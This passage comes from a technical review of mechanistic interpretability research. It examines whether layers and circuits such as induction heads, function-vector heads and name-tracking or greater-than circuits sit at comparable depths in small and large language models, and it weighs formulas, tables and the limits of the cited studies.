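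Wolfram and Schein compared the layers of every pair among 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The most similar layers tended to be at similar relative depths, and middle layers matched as well as early and late ones.

The match was looser between models of very different sizes, such as Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and Mistral 7B, which has 32. Their early layers corresponded almost one to one, many middle layers of the Llama model matched only a few in the Mistral model, and the late layers all resembled one another. Wolfram and Schein describe this pattern as typical, with the first 15 to 20 layers generally matching one to one. They suggest that any model needs these early layers to parse its input, whereas the middle layers may do more optional work that a small model compresses.

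This is a problem for simple stretching, because layer 15 is at a relative depth of 0.47 in Mistral 7B but only 0.19 in Llama 3.1 70B. If the one-to-one match holds up to layer 15, the early layers correspond by layer number, and the remaining 17 layers of Mistral 7B correspond to the remaining 65 layers of Llama 3.1 70B.

Wolfram and Schein's statistical test can't decide between these patterns. It asks whether similarity is higher near the diagonal than away from it, and for models with $n$ and $m$ layers ($n \ge m$) it counts layers $i$ and $j$ as near the diagonal if

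$$j \le i \le j + n - m$$

For Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, this band includes 49 of the 80 Llama layers for each Mistral layer, or 61% of all layer pairs. It contains the lines for a fixed layer index ($i = j$), a fixed distance from the output ($i = j + 48$) and stretching. Similarity was higher inside the band for every pair of models, even after Wolfram and Schein allowed for the resemblance between neighbouring layers (the largest p-value was 0.005). This is strong evidence that models go through similar stages in the same order, but the test does not determine how those stages are spaced.

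The result also depends on the input text. Film reviews gave a diagonal similar to that of other web text, but some other kinds of input gave different patterns. Gemma 2 9B and its instruction-tuned version matched at all depths on web text, but their later layers were much less similar on prompts that test instruction-following. Circuit researchers usually use narrow templates, such as the sentence about John, Mary and the drink, so a correspondence measured on web text may not hold for their prompts.

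### Matching all the layers at once

Matching each layer separately to its best partner can pair several layers with the same partner and leave others unmatched. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, prevent this by matching all the layers together. Each layer of one model has an equal amount of "mass" to distribute over the layers of the other, and each of those layers must receive an equal amount. The algorithm minimizes the total mass moved, weighted by how differently the neurons in each pair of layers respond to the same prompts.

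The method was applied to Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 2,552 prompts. The resulting plans were strongly diagonal, and single layers of a shallower model spread their mass over several consecutive layers of a deeper one. In these results, only the order of the layers is a finding about the models. Once the order is preserved, the stretching follows, because the method gives every layer in a model an equal share of the mass. For example, Qwen2.5 0.5B has 24 layers and Qwen2.5 3B has 36. The first 12 layers of the small model hold half the mass, so a plan that preserves order must match them to exactly the first 18 layers of the large one. The plan could not show a one-to-one match between the first 12 layers of both models, even if that match were real.

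The preference for that order was also slight. Shah and Khosla used each plan to reconstruct one model's activations from the other's and measured the correlation with the true values. They then shuffled the layer pairings but kept the best matching of neurons within each pair.

| Models | Optimised layers | Shuffled layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | 0.558 | 0.510 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B and 3B | 0.510 | 0.494 |
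| Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 |

Shah and Khosla expected the shuffled version to do reasonably well, because it still matches neurons optimally. Even so, the small gaps mean that a layer at the wrong depth works nearly as well for the reconstruction as one at the right depth.

Shah and Khosla also found no clear ordering when they matched each layer independently, including when they scored matches by how well one layer linearly predicted another. This seems to conflict with the diagonal that Csordás and colleagues found using linear maps. The two studies used different models, and Shah and Khosla averaged activations over all the tokens in a prompt, which may have blurred differences between layers.

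### From matching layers to locating circuits

Layers at different depths can be similar because each one adds to the residual stream without replacing what is there. Csordás and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 70B was often close to 1. A layer that matches layer 40 of a large model will therefore match layers 39 and 41 almost as well, which widens the diagonal in a layer-by-layer similarity plot into a band.

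The ice-climbing example suggests how wide the band can be. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and Gemma 2 9B has 42, so layer 10 of Llama is at a relative depth of 0.31 and layer 20 of Gemma is at 0.48. Matching relative depths exactly would pair Llama's layer 10 with Gemma's layer 13. Yet layers 10 and 20 shared 7 of 10 neighbours, at least for that text, even though their difference in relative depth would equal 13 layers in an 80-layer model.

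Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, measured how much similarity the residual stream can produce without trained layers. For each of 1,456 words, they found the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later. They then scored how similarly different models arrange these directions, where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated models score about 0. Comparing these directions is closer to comparing what circuits do than comparing activations is, because the directions depend on a layer's effect on the output.

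Across 23 language models from five families, the score rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 at 87% depth. But when Murphy and Brostow gave the layers of ten models random weights and kept only the trained matrix that converts the final residual stream into token scores, the score was still 0.57, because the stream carried the matrix's structure back through the untrained layers. The trained layers added only 0.21. They also compared models only at matching relative depths, so their result doesn't show whether some other pairing would fit better.

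A circuit can move within such a band and be hard to detect. Suppose a 20-layer model writes the name "Mary" into the stream at layer 10 (relative depth 0.5), while a 40-layer model does so at layer 28 (0.7). The streams then differ only between those depths, and only in the part that represents the name. If that part makes up 1% of the stream's squared length, a linear map that misses only that part has a relative error of 0.1. The diagonal could therefore look the same even if the circuit had moved by a fifth of the stack.

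Whole-layer similarity can also miss the distinctions that circuits depend on. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared how 16 models arrange sentences relative to one another. The correlation between models was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. Two models can thus both separate sentences about sport from sentences about cooking, yet differ in which of several similar sentences they represent as most alike.

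Wu and Khosla then changed the sentences given to one model in each pair. Swapping who did what, such as changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president", barely reduced the similarity at any relative depth. This measure would therefore be of little help in finding where a model computes who gave the drink to whom. Changes to negation had a much larger effect, reducing the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. That effect was smallest in the first layer, grew through the middle layers and shrank again near the output, so layer similarity can give some information about depth for some distinctions.

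It is still reasonable to use layer similarity to guide a search. If two models have the same information available at the same relative depth, the inputs that a head uses in the small model are available in the large model from the matching layer onwards. That layer is the earliest plausible position for the head's counterpart, but the counterpart could be much deeper, since those inputs usually remain available.

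In the layer-skipping experiments on the Llama models, skipping layers in the second half hardly affected later tokens, so the parts of a circuit that prepare information at one token for use at a later one are probably in the first half. In the drink example, these would include a head that marks the second "John" as a repeat, but not a name mover, which acts at the final token and could be in either half.

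If layers are matched by relative depth, a head at layer 10 of Mistral 7B has its counterpart at layer 25 of Llama 3.1 70B, while Wolfram and Schein's one-to-one match between early layers puts it at layer 10. A search for the counterpart should cover at least layers 10 to 25 and identify the head by what it does.

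## Induction heads and function-vector heads in small and large models

Matching heads by function requires a test that doesn't refer to layers, and there is a simple one for induction heads. Researchers have applied it to models with 2 to 48 layers, so these heads are a good first case for the three hypotheses about depth.

### Why induction takes two layers

The "Dursley" example involved two heads, a previous-token head and an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If the current token A has appeared before, the induction head raises the score of B, the token that followed it.

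A single head can't do this. It sets its attention weights by comparing a query, calculated from the residual stream at the current position, with a key calculated from the stream at each earlier position. In the first layer, the key at "urs" depends only on the token "urs" and perhaps its position, not on the "D" before it. The previous-token head solves this by copying "D" into the stream at "urs". Heads within a layer work in parallel, so a head whose key depends on that copy must be in a later layer.

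Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head blend the key at position $j$ with the key from the position before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number the model learns for each head, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. The blend adds information about the previous token to each key, which otherwise requires a previous-token head. With blended keys, one-layer models showed the abrupt improvement in using context early in training that otherwise appeared only in deeper models. The two-layer minimum therefore results from how standard attention builds its keys.

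Direct evidence also supports the two steps. In a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research studied two-layer attention-only models, which usually had one head of each type. Replacing the first head's attention with exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the head. A simple approximation of the induction head recovered about 65%, and including matches of two tokens in a row added another 10%.

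GPT-2 models may have a second way to do induction. An earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. This also takes two layers, so the minimum depth is the same.

### The prefix-matching score

To find induction heads, researchers give a model a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. Random tokens have no meaning to help the model guess, so the repetition is the only clue to what comes next. If the text begins "cup fog nine cup", an ideal induction head puts all its attention at the second "cup" on "fog". For $n$ random tokens and one repeat, the prefix-matching score is

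$$PS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_{n+i,\;i+1}$$

where $A_{p,q}$ is the share of its attention that the head gives to position $q$ when it processes position $p$. The score runs from 0 to 1. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use 50 tokens and average over 1,000 sequences. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.01 on this test.

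Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to copy, meaning that it raises the score of the token it attends to. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads scored well on prefix matching but lowered the score of the attended token, so they were not induction heads. A search based on prefix matching alone would count these heads in large models but find no such heads in small ones. If they sit at unusual depths, including them would shift the average depth measured for large models.

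### From the last layer to the first half

Olsson and colleagues trained small models with one to six layers, some with MLP blocks and some without, and examined larger models with 4 to 40 layers. In the small attention-only models, induction heads formed in the last layer. In the five- and six-layer models with MLP blocks, more of them formed in the second-to-last layer. In the 24- and 40-layer models, most formed in the first half of the layers.

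The heads' relative depth fell from 0.8 or more in the small models to below 0.5 in the large ones. Stretching would have kept relative depth constant, so heads in the second-to-last layer of a six-layer model (0.83) would be at layer 20 of 24 and layer 33 of 40. If the heads had stayed a fixed distance from the output, they would be deeper still.

The shift is probably real, but its size is hard to attribute to depth alone. The two series were trained on different versions of the data, and the larger models included some heads that could attend only to nearby tokens. The small models were also trained on only about 10 billion tokens, while the published training schedule implies more than 130 billion for the larger series.

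The pattern is also less clear in other models. In a second replication published with the paper, Tom Lieberum found potential induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards. His example in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL is in layer 21.

### What a minimum layer can explain

The simplest explanation for the shift is that induction heads can't form before layer 2, counting from 1. Layer 2 is the last layer of a two-layer model but only 5% of the way through a 40-layer one. If induction heads always formed in layer 2, their relative depth would fall as $2/L$, where $L$ is the number of layers.

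This fully explains where the heads form in the two-layer model, because only one layer is possible, but it doesn't explain where they form even in a six-layer attention-only model. Induction heads could have formed in layer 2 of that model, but they formed in layer 6.

A weaker version treats layer 2 as a floor and lets the heads spread evenly over all the layers from there to the output. Their average relative depth would then be

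$$\frac{1}{L}\cdot\frac{2+L}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{L}$$

The table compares both versions with the positions that Olsson and colleagues report. The two middle columns are calculated from the layer counts.

| Model | All heads in layer 2 | Even spread from layer 2 | Reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, attention only | 1.00 | 1.00 | Last layer (1.00) |
| 6 layers, attention only | 0.33 | 0.67 | Last layer (1.00) |
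| 6 layers, with MLP blocks | 0.33 | 0.67 | More in second-to-last (0.83) |
| 24 layers | 0.08 | 0.54 | Majority before 0.50 |
| 40 layers | 0.05 | 0.53 | Majority before 0.50 |

The floor alone can lower the average relative depth from 1.00 to 0.53, even if models arrange their heads above it in the same way. This is a large effect for such a weak assumption, and any comparison that includes very shallow models has to allow for it. But an even spread above the floor puts the heads too early in the six-layer models and, if anything, slightly too deep in the 24- and 40-layer ones. The six-layer models are the stronger evidence against an even spread. In the two largest models, an even spread predicts that just under half the heads come before the midpoint, so a bare majority there would count only weakly against it.

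The distance between the two steps also varies. In Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) identified a previous-token head in layer 3 and an induction head in layer 4, counting from 0. Layer 4 is the earliest layer that can use the output of layer 3, but the previous-token head could have been in layer 0. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a model whose attention heads build their keys and values from a shared compressed vector. Its previous-token heads were in layers 1 to 5, while all five induction heads were in layer 12. The paper suggests that the compression forces the induction heads into one layer, but with only one model, this is just a hypothesis.

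### One depth for many heads

In larger models, induction may not have a single depth. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranked the 208 heads of Gemma 2 2B by a measure not based on induction. Four of the top fifteen were induction heads, in layers 4, 15, 17 and 22 of a 26-layer model. Whether layers are counted from 0 or 1, these heads range from less than a fifth of the way up the model to more than four-fifths. The strongest, in layer 15, had an induction score of 0.94. Reporting only that head would place induction past the middle of the model and miss the head in layer 4.

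*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether the spread of induction heads across layers matters to behaviour. The study measured how strongly models favour the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. It then disabled the same number of induction heads in the first half of the layers, in the second half, or throughout the model. In Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models, disabling heads in either half did less damage than disabling them throughout, which suggests that the important heads are not all in one half.

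A peak layer is therefore a poor summary of where induction happens in these models. It may be adequate for a small model, since Venkatesh found one dominant induction head in Pythia 160M but only scattered high induction scores in Pythia 1.4B and 6.9B.

Olsson and colleagues describe three heads from their 40-layer model in detail. All three repeat random sequences, but one mainly copies text literally (layer 21), one matches words across languages (layer 7), and one matches abstract patterns such as a month followed by an animal. The third head's position is unclear because it is given as layer 8 in the paper's table and layer 26 in its text. A score based on random tokens counts all three as induction heads, so a change in the average depth of induction heads could come from a change in the proportions of each type.

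### Function-vector heads

Induction can't complete every pattern in a prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", a model should answer "slow", but "slow" has not appeared, so there is nothing to copy. The model has to infer that the task is to give opposites. Function-vector (FV) heads are attention heads whose output encodes the task that the examples imply. The sum of these heads' average outputs is called a function vector, and adding it to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without useful examples.

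Yin and Steinhardt find these heads with a form of activation patching:

1. They run the model on prompts with ten correct examples of a task and average the output of each head.
2. They shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "short", which hides the task.
3. They run the model on the shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

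For head $a$, shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ and correct answer $y$, the FV score is

$$S_{FV}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

where $\bar a$ is the head's average output for that task. They average the result over 37 tasks, including antonyms, translation and capital cities. Unlike the prefix-matching score, which describes only where a head attends, the FV score measures an effect on the answer.

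Yin and Steinhardt scored every attention head in 12 models (seven sizes of Pythia, four of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B) for induction and function-vector (FV) behavior, then compared the top 2% on each score. Induction heads were generally in early-middle layers, and FV heads were slightly deeper. In seven of the models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. Still, in most models the top FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

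Yin and Steinhardt do not report a trend in relative depth with model size, and the smallest models could not support a precise one. The table shows why for six of the twelve models. The layer and head counts come from their paper, and the last three columns are calculated from those counts.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads in top 2% | One layer as a share of depth | Relative depth of layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
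| Pythia 70M | 6 | 48 | about 1 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 144 | about 3 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 128 | about 3 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 384 | about 8 | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 1,024 | about 20 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,200 | 24 | 0.021 | 0.042 |

In Pythia 70M, the "average layer" of the top induction heads is based on about one head, and moving that head by one layer would change the result by 0.167. Since a head's layer may also vary between random seeds, a difference of this size between Pythia 70M and a larger model would mean little. The last column is another reason to doubt the simple minimum-layer explanation, because early-middle layers in a 32- or 48-layer model are well beyond layer 2.

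### Order without a fixed position

The order of these heads looks more stable than their positions, which are hard to determine. Previous-token heads have to come before the induction heads that use their output. FV heads tend to come after induction heads in models with 6 to 48 layers, even though the relative depth of induction heads appears to vary much more over that range. A researcher who has found the induction heads in a new model could reasonably start looking for FV heads a little deeper.

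But the second ordering is only a tendency. The FV mechanism is not known to require an induction head in an earlier layer, and Yin and Steinhardt call it speculative that FV heads are deeper because they do more abstract work.

Yin and Steinhardt's training results suggest a more concrete connection between induction heads and FV heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads around step 16,000. Many of the final FV heads had scored highly for induction earlier in training, then lost that score as their FV score rose. They found no heads that changed in the other direction.

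When induction heads become function-vector (FV) heads during training, the measured depth of induction could change even though every head stays in its layer. The heads that become FV heads are deeper on average than those that remain induction heads, so the average depth of the remaining induction heads should fall. A model trained for longer could then appear to do induction in earlier layers. This may explain part of the difference between the small and large models of Olsson and colleagues, though nobody has measured how much.

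The choice of behaviour also matters. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector (FV) heads reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt about as little as removing random heads. Removing FV heads while keeping the top induction heads reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In Pythia 70M, removing the two types had similar effects.

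This change can shift a circuit's centre of mass without changing any head's relative depth, as the extra name movers did in the earlier example. If induction heads sit at a relative depth of 0.4 and FV heads at 0.5 in every model, the centre of mass is 0.45 in a small model where both matter equally and 0.5 in a large one where only the FV heads matter.

The result depends on how in-context learning is measured. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing FV heads did, although the difference was smaller in larger models.

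### Moving induction heads by changing how a model trains

All these comparisons involve models that differ in size. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) show that induction heads can lie in different places even when the final size is the same. They trained two models with about 3 billion parameters and 36 layers on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. One had all 36 layers from the start. The other began with 4 layers and grew by repeatedly duplicating its middle four, with the copies then training independently.

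The first duplication turns layers 0, 1, 2, 3 into 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, where each number is the original layer that a layer came from. The next duplication copies the middle four of these eight layers, which continues the repeating sequence. In the 36-layer model, copies of the original layer 2 are at layers 2, 6, 10, ..., 34, counting from 0.

Kapl and colleagues traced the origins of the twelve heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the finished model. Ten descended from two heads in layer 2 of the four-layer model, both of which already had high scores before the first duplication. Strong induction heads were spaced at multiples of four layers, from the first eight layers into the later part of the stack. The model that had 36 layers from the start had no comparable pattern.

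Layer 2 was the third of the original four layers, at a relative depth of 0.75, and its nine copies sit at relative depths from 0.08 to 0.97 in the final model. Stretching would have put its heads at the 27th of 36 layers. The three hypotheses about larger models all assume that a computation in the small model has one counterpart in the large one, but here it has several.

Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at this size, so the exact difference in average depth between the two could partly be chance. Chance is less likely to explain the repetition, because its spacing matches the size of the duplicated block.

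The grown model also complicates the ordering of induction and FV heads. Six of its twelve strongest FV heads come from two heads in layer 3 of the original model. Each copy of layer 3 directly follows a copy of layer 2, so the original order holds within every block of four layers. It does not hold across the whole stack, because a copy of layer 3 near the input comes long before a copy of layer 2 near the output. Comparing the average layers of the two types would hide this alternation.

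The training curriculum, like layer duplication, can affect where induction heads form. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) compared models trained on natural text alone with models whose curriculum also targeted induction, using the same amount of computation. The altered curriculum moved the peak in copying scores to an earlier layer and produced a broader set of weak induction heads. Overall scores on standard in-context learning benchmarks remained similar at each model size, so models that perform equally well on these benchmarks can have induction heads at different depths.

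## Name-tracking, number and grammar circuits across sizes

Working out who received the drink takes a longer chain of heads, including induction heads, than induction does, so there are more layer positions to compare between models. Researchers have used this task and a few others about numbers and grammar for some of the broadest comparisons of circuits across model sizes and families. Most of these studies test whether the same steps recur, and only some report the layers where they occur.

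### From two names to one

In indirect object identification, the task from the drink example, a single attention head isn't enough to find the answer. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes small models trained on a version of the task with six possible names. A model without attention gave every name the same probability, about 17%. A model with one layer and one head narrowed the choice to the two names in the prompt but gave each about 50%, because the head could copy a name but couldn't also determine which one to copy.

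In GPT-2 small, duplicate-token heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers share that work. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) also lists induction heads, which do the same job as the duplicate-token heads through a different mechanism, and negative name movers, which attend to the names but lower their scores. The S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to both occurrences of "John".

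*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) gives the layout of this circuit, counting layers from 0. Two of the name movers are in layer 9, at a relative depth of 0.83, calculated as (index + 1)/L. Two other heads of the circuit are also in layer 9, ten are in layers 10 and 11, and ten are in layer 8 or earlier.

Some of the later heads are backups that can mask the effect of ablating the name movers. *Interpretability in the Wild* found that removing the three main name movers shrank the gap between the scores of "Mary" and "John" by only 5%. Several backup heads in layers 9 and 10 have attention patterns like those of name movers, and one negative head in layer 10 began to help after the removal. An ablation profile could therefore show little effect in the layers where GPT-2 small normally copies the name. If a larger model had stronger backups, ablation could make its circuit look earlier even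 if no head had moved.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, and found every type of component active. Its negative mover head is in layer 19, a relative depth of 0.83 if the count starts from 0. The negative head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small is at 0.92. If the circuit stretched in proportion to the number of layers, that head's counterpart in GPT-2 Medium would be in layer 21. This is off by two layers, the same share of the model's depth as one layer in GPT-2 small. If the head stayed at the same layer index, it would be in layer 10, which is off by nine.

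The two heads may not be counterparts, however, because they share the label "negative mover" but may differ in function. The one in GPT-2 small attends to all the names, which may hedge the model's prediction, while Merullo and colleagues suggest that the one in GPT-2 Medium lowers the subject's score directly.

### Edge attribution on four tasks

Tigges and colleagues compared such circuits across model sizes. They measured task performance in Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those up to 2.8 billion. Besides indirect object identification, they used three tasks:

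- Greater-than: after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should prefer a number above 32. The score is the total probability of 33 to 99 minus that of 00 to 32.
- Subject-verb agreement: after "The keys on the cabinet", the model should prefer "are" to "is".
- Gendered pronouns: after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", it should prefer "he" to "she".

By the end of training, all the models except the 70M one performed about equally well on each task, so differences between the larger models' circuits are unlikely to come from differences in ability.

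To find the circuits, they used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a fast approximation to activation patching. The method estimates what patching would do from two quantities: how much an activation differs between the normal and the corrupted prompt, and how strongly the score responds to a small change in that activation. Li and Subramani write the version for a whole component $c$ as

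$$\hat{e}_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\top} \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial a_c}$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the normal and corrupted prompts, $z$ and $z'$ their embeddings, $a_c$ the component's activation and $L$ the score. The sum averages the gradient over $m$ points on a straight line between the two prompts.

Averaging the gradients matters because the gradient at the normal prompt can be close to zero even for an important component. Suppose an activation changes by 2 and the gradients at five points are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, with the last point nearest the normal prompt. The last gradient alone gives an estimated effect of 0, while the average gradient of 0.2 gives 0.4. The number of runs doesn't depend on model size.

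Tigges and colleagues applied this idea to edges, the connections between components. They ranked the edges by the absolute value of their scores, then used a binary search over sets of up to 5% of all edges to find the smallest set that met their 80% threshold. They repeated the search at checkpoints throughout training.

### The same steps in different heads

For the name-tracking task, they also checked what the heads do. They used path patching, which changes one head's output only as it reaches a chosen later head or the final prediction, and holds the other heads fixed. This let them divide the circuit into three steps and ask how much of each step the known types of head explain:

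1. Of all the direct effects that heads have on the answer, what share comes from name movers and copy-suppression heads (heads that lower the score of a repeated token)?
2. Of all the effects that earlier heads have on the name movers, what share comes from S-inhibition heads?
3. Of all the effects that earlier heads have on the S-inhibition heads, what share comes from induction and duplicate-token heads?

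The shares were generally above 50% in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the first step. They stayed fairly level during training once the circuit had formed. This is good evidence that Pythia models of different sizes solve the task in the same way.

Some of the circuit's components differed between models. Pythia 160M has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while the larger models do. Since these heads act at the start of the chain, adding them would tend to shift the circuit's centre of mass towards the input even if every other head kept its relative depth. Copy-suppression heads help Pythia models by lowering the score of the wrong name, but in GPT-2 small they hurt by lowering the score of the right one. An ablation measure that sets negative effects to zero would therefore count these heads in Pythia models and ignore them in GPT-2 small.

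None of these experiments tested whether the circuit's depth is constant. The three shares don't include layer numbers, and an algorithm can recur at any depth that preserves the order of its steps. If the name movers were in layer 9 of a 12-layer model, counting from 1, the shares could be the same whether their counterparts in a 32-layer model were in layer 9 (a fixed layer index), layer 24 (stretching) or layer 29 (a shift).

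The head tests would suit a depth comparison because they don't refer to layers. For example, to test whether a head copies names, Tigges and colleagues pass a name through the head's output matrices and check whether that name is among the five highest-scoring tokens. But they list individual heads only for Pythia 160M. The closest available measurement for this task in larger Pythia models is Venkatesh's, which finds the top heads in layers 8, 12 and 16. Dividing these layer numbers by the number of layers in the model gives no clear evidence of a shift in relative depth.

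The position of a computation can change considerably during the training of a single model, as it did in Pythia 160M. Head 6 in layer 4 (relative depth 0.42) began to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. The main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence and supports the greater-than task, was in layer 5 (0.50). It lost this behaviour late in training, just as a head in layer 11 (1.00) showed more of it.

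If those two heads were the whole mechanism, its relative depth would have doubled without any change in model size. The scores measure how clearly a head shows a behaviour, not how much the model depends on it, so the actual shift in depth may be smaller. Even so, a single checkpoint of a small model is an unreliable basis for comparison, because smaller models kept fewer of the same components in their circuits from one checkpoint to the next than larger models did.

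### Circuits that grow with the model

Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both name-tracking and agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. If these figures cover the six Pythia sizes from 70M to 2.8B, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the greater-than result is significant individually. But all four correlations are positive, which makes the trend more credible than any of the weaker correlations would alone.

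Tigges and colleagues interpret the growth as more heads taking on the same role, not as heads becoming more specialised. A larger model might have five name movers where a smaller one has two, so a study that reported only the depth of the deepest name mover could find a shift that the average depth doesn't show.

For the two grammar tasks, it is hard to devise a test for matching components across models. MLP blocks do most of the computation, and researchers have no standard behavioural tests for them like those for induction heads or name movers. Every layer has an MLP block, so finding one in a circuit is little evidence that it corresponds to a block in another model.

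### Depth curves for thirty circuits

Li and Subramani measured depth directly, drawing cumulative curves for six tasks in each of five models. The tasks were name-tracking, two-digit addition, Boolean expressions, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B. No two models are different sizes from the same family, so the curves can show how depth varies with the task, the family and the method, but not whether it changes with model size.

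For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of components. A component belonged to the task's circuit if it appeared in at least half of these selections.

At the 10% setting, the average distance of the EAP-IG circuits from an even spread was 0.15 and 0.11 in the two Gemma models and 0.28 to 0.31 in the others, a gap that the dominance of MLP blocks in the Gemma circuits can explain. The average selections for a name-tracking prompt show how quickly the make-up changes with circuit size:

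| Model | Top 1%: heads / MLP blocks | Top 10%: heads / MLP blocks | Top 30%: heads / MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 / 3 | 1.8 / 22.2 | 45.4 / 25.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.6 / 4.4 | 48.2 / 21.8 | 182.9 / 27.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.8 / 11.2 | 88.7 / 30.3 | 321.6 / 35.4 |

In Gemma 2, the circuits for name-tracking and for Boolean expressions were identical, so their depth curves were too. This doesn't show that the model tracks names and evaluates logic at the same depth, because the makeup of the name-tracking circuit depended heavily on the attribution method. In Gemma 2 2B, attention heads made up 5% of that circuit under EAP-IG and 81% under RelP.

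The problem also occurs in models other than Gemma. On average, removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads, in layer 15, gave 47% of its attention to the names in the name-tracking task and 34% to the digits in addition. The depth of a "name-tracking circuit" found this way is therefore largely the depth of components the model uses for many tasks.

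The top 1% of components lay in earlier layers than larger selections did, except for addition in the two Gemma models. But the top-1% circuit for addition in those models contained only about two components, both MLP blocks. In the instruction-tuned Gemma model, no component reached the top 1% in half the name-tracking prompts, so those prompts had no circuit to locate.

The exception may still reflect something real about addition. When Li and Subramani removed the components found in addition's circuit but not in another task's, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. No other task showed so large a gap.

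A circuit's depth changes with its size, so the rule for choosing that size can affect a comparison between models. Tigges and colleagues fixed the performance a circuit must preserve and let the percentage of components vary. Pythia 160M has 156 heads and MLP blocks, and Pythia 410M has 408. If each model needed 80 of them, the circuit would include 51% of the smaller model but only 20% of the larger one. The larger model's circuit might then look earlier because it includes a smaller share of the components. Fixing the percentage avoids that difference but can produce another, as the mix of heads and MLP blocks in Gemma and Qwen shows.

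A circuit's measured depth also depends on the unit of analysis. Li and Subramani built circuits from individual MLP neurons as well as from components, and under EAP-IG the neuron circuit was earlier than the component circuit in only three of the thirty combinations.

### Comparing two numbers in six models

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, 2026) studied a different greater-than task and reported the layers of individual heads. Their prompts have the form "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", which the model should answer with "Yes" or "No". They used this form instead of the sentence about the war to avoid induction-like behaviour. Four Qwen models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B Instruct all scored at least 98%.

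To find the relevant heads, they swapped the two numbers so that the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They then ran the model on the swapped prompt while restoring one head's original output at the last token. An effect of 0 means the restoration left the answer unchanged, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the original answer.

The table gives the strongest head in each model as layer.head, counting from 0. The last two columns are calculated from the published layers and effects. The centre of mass covers only the ten strongest heads, because the published lists stop there.

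| Model | Layers | Strongest head | Effect | Second-strongest effect | Relative depth of strongest head | Centre of mass of top ten |
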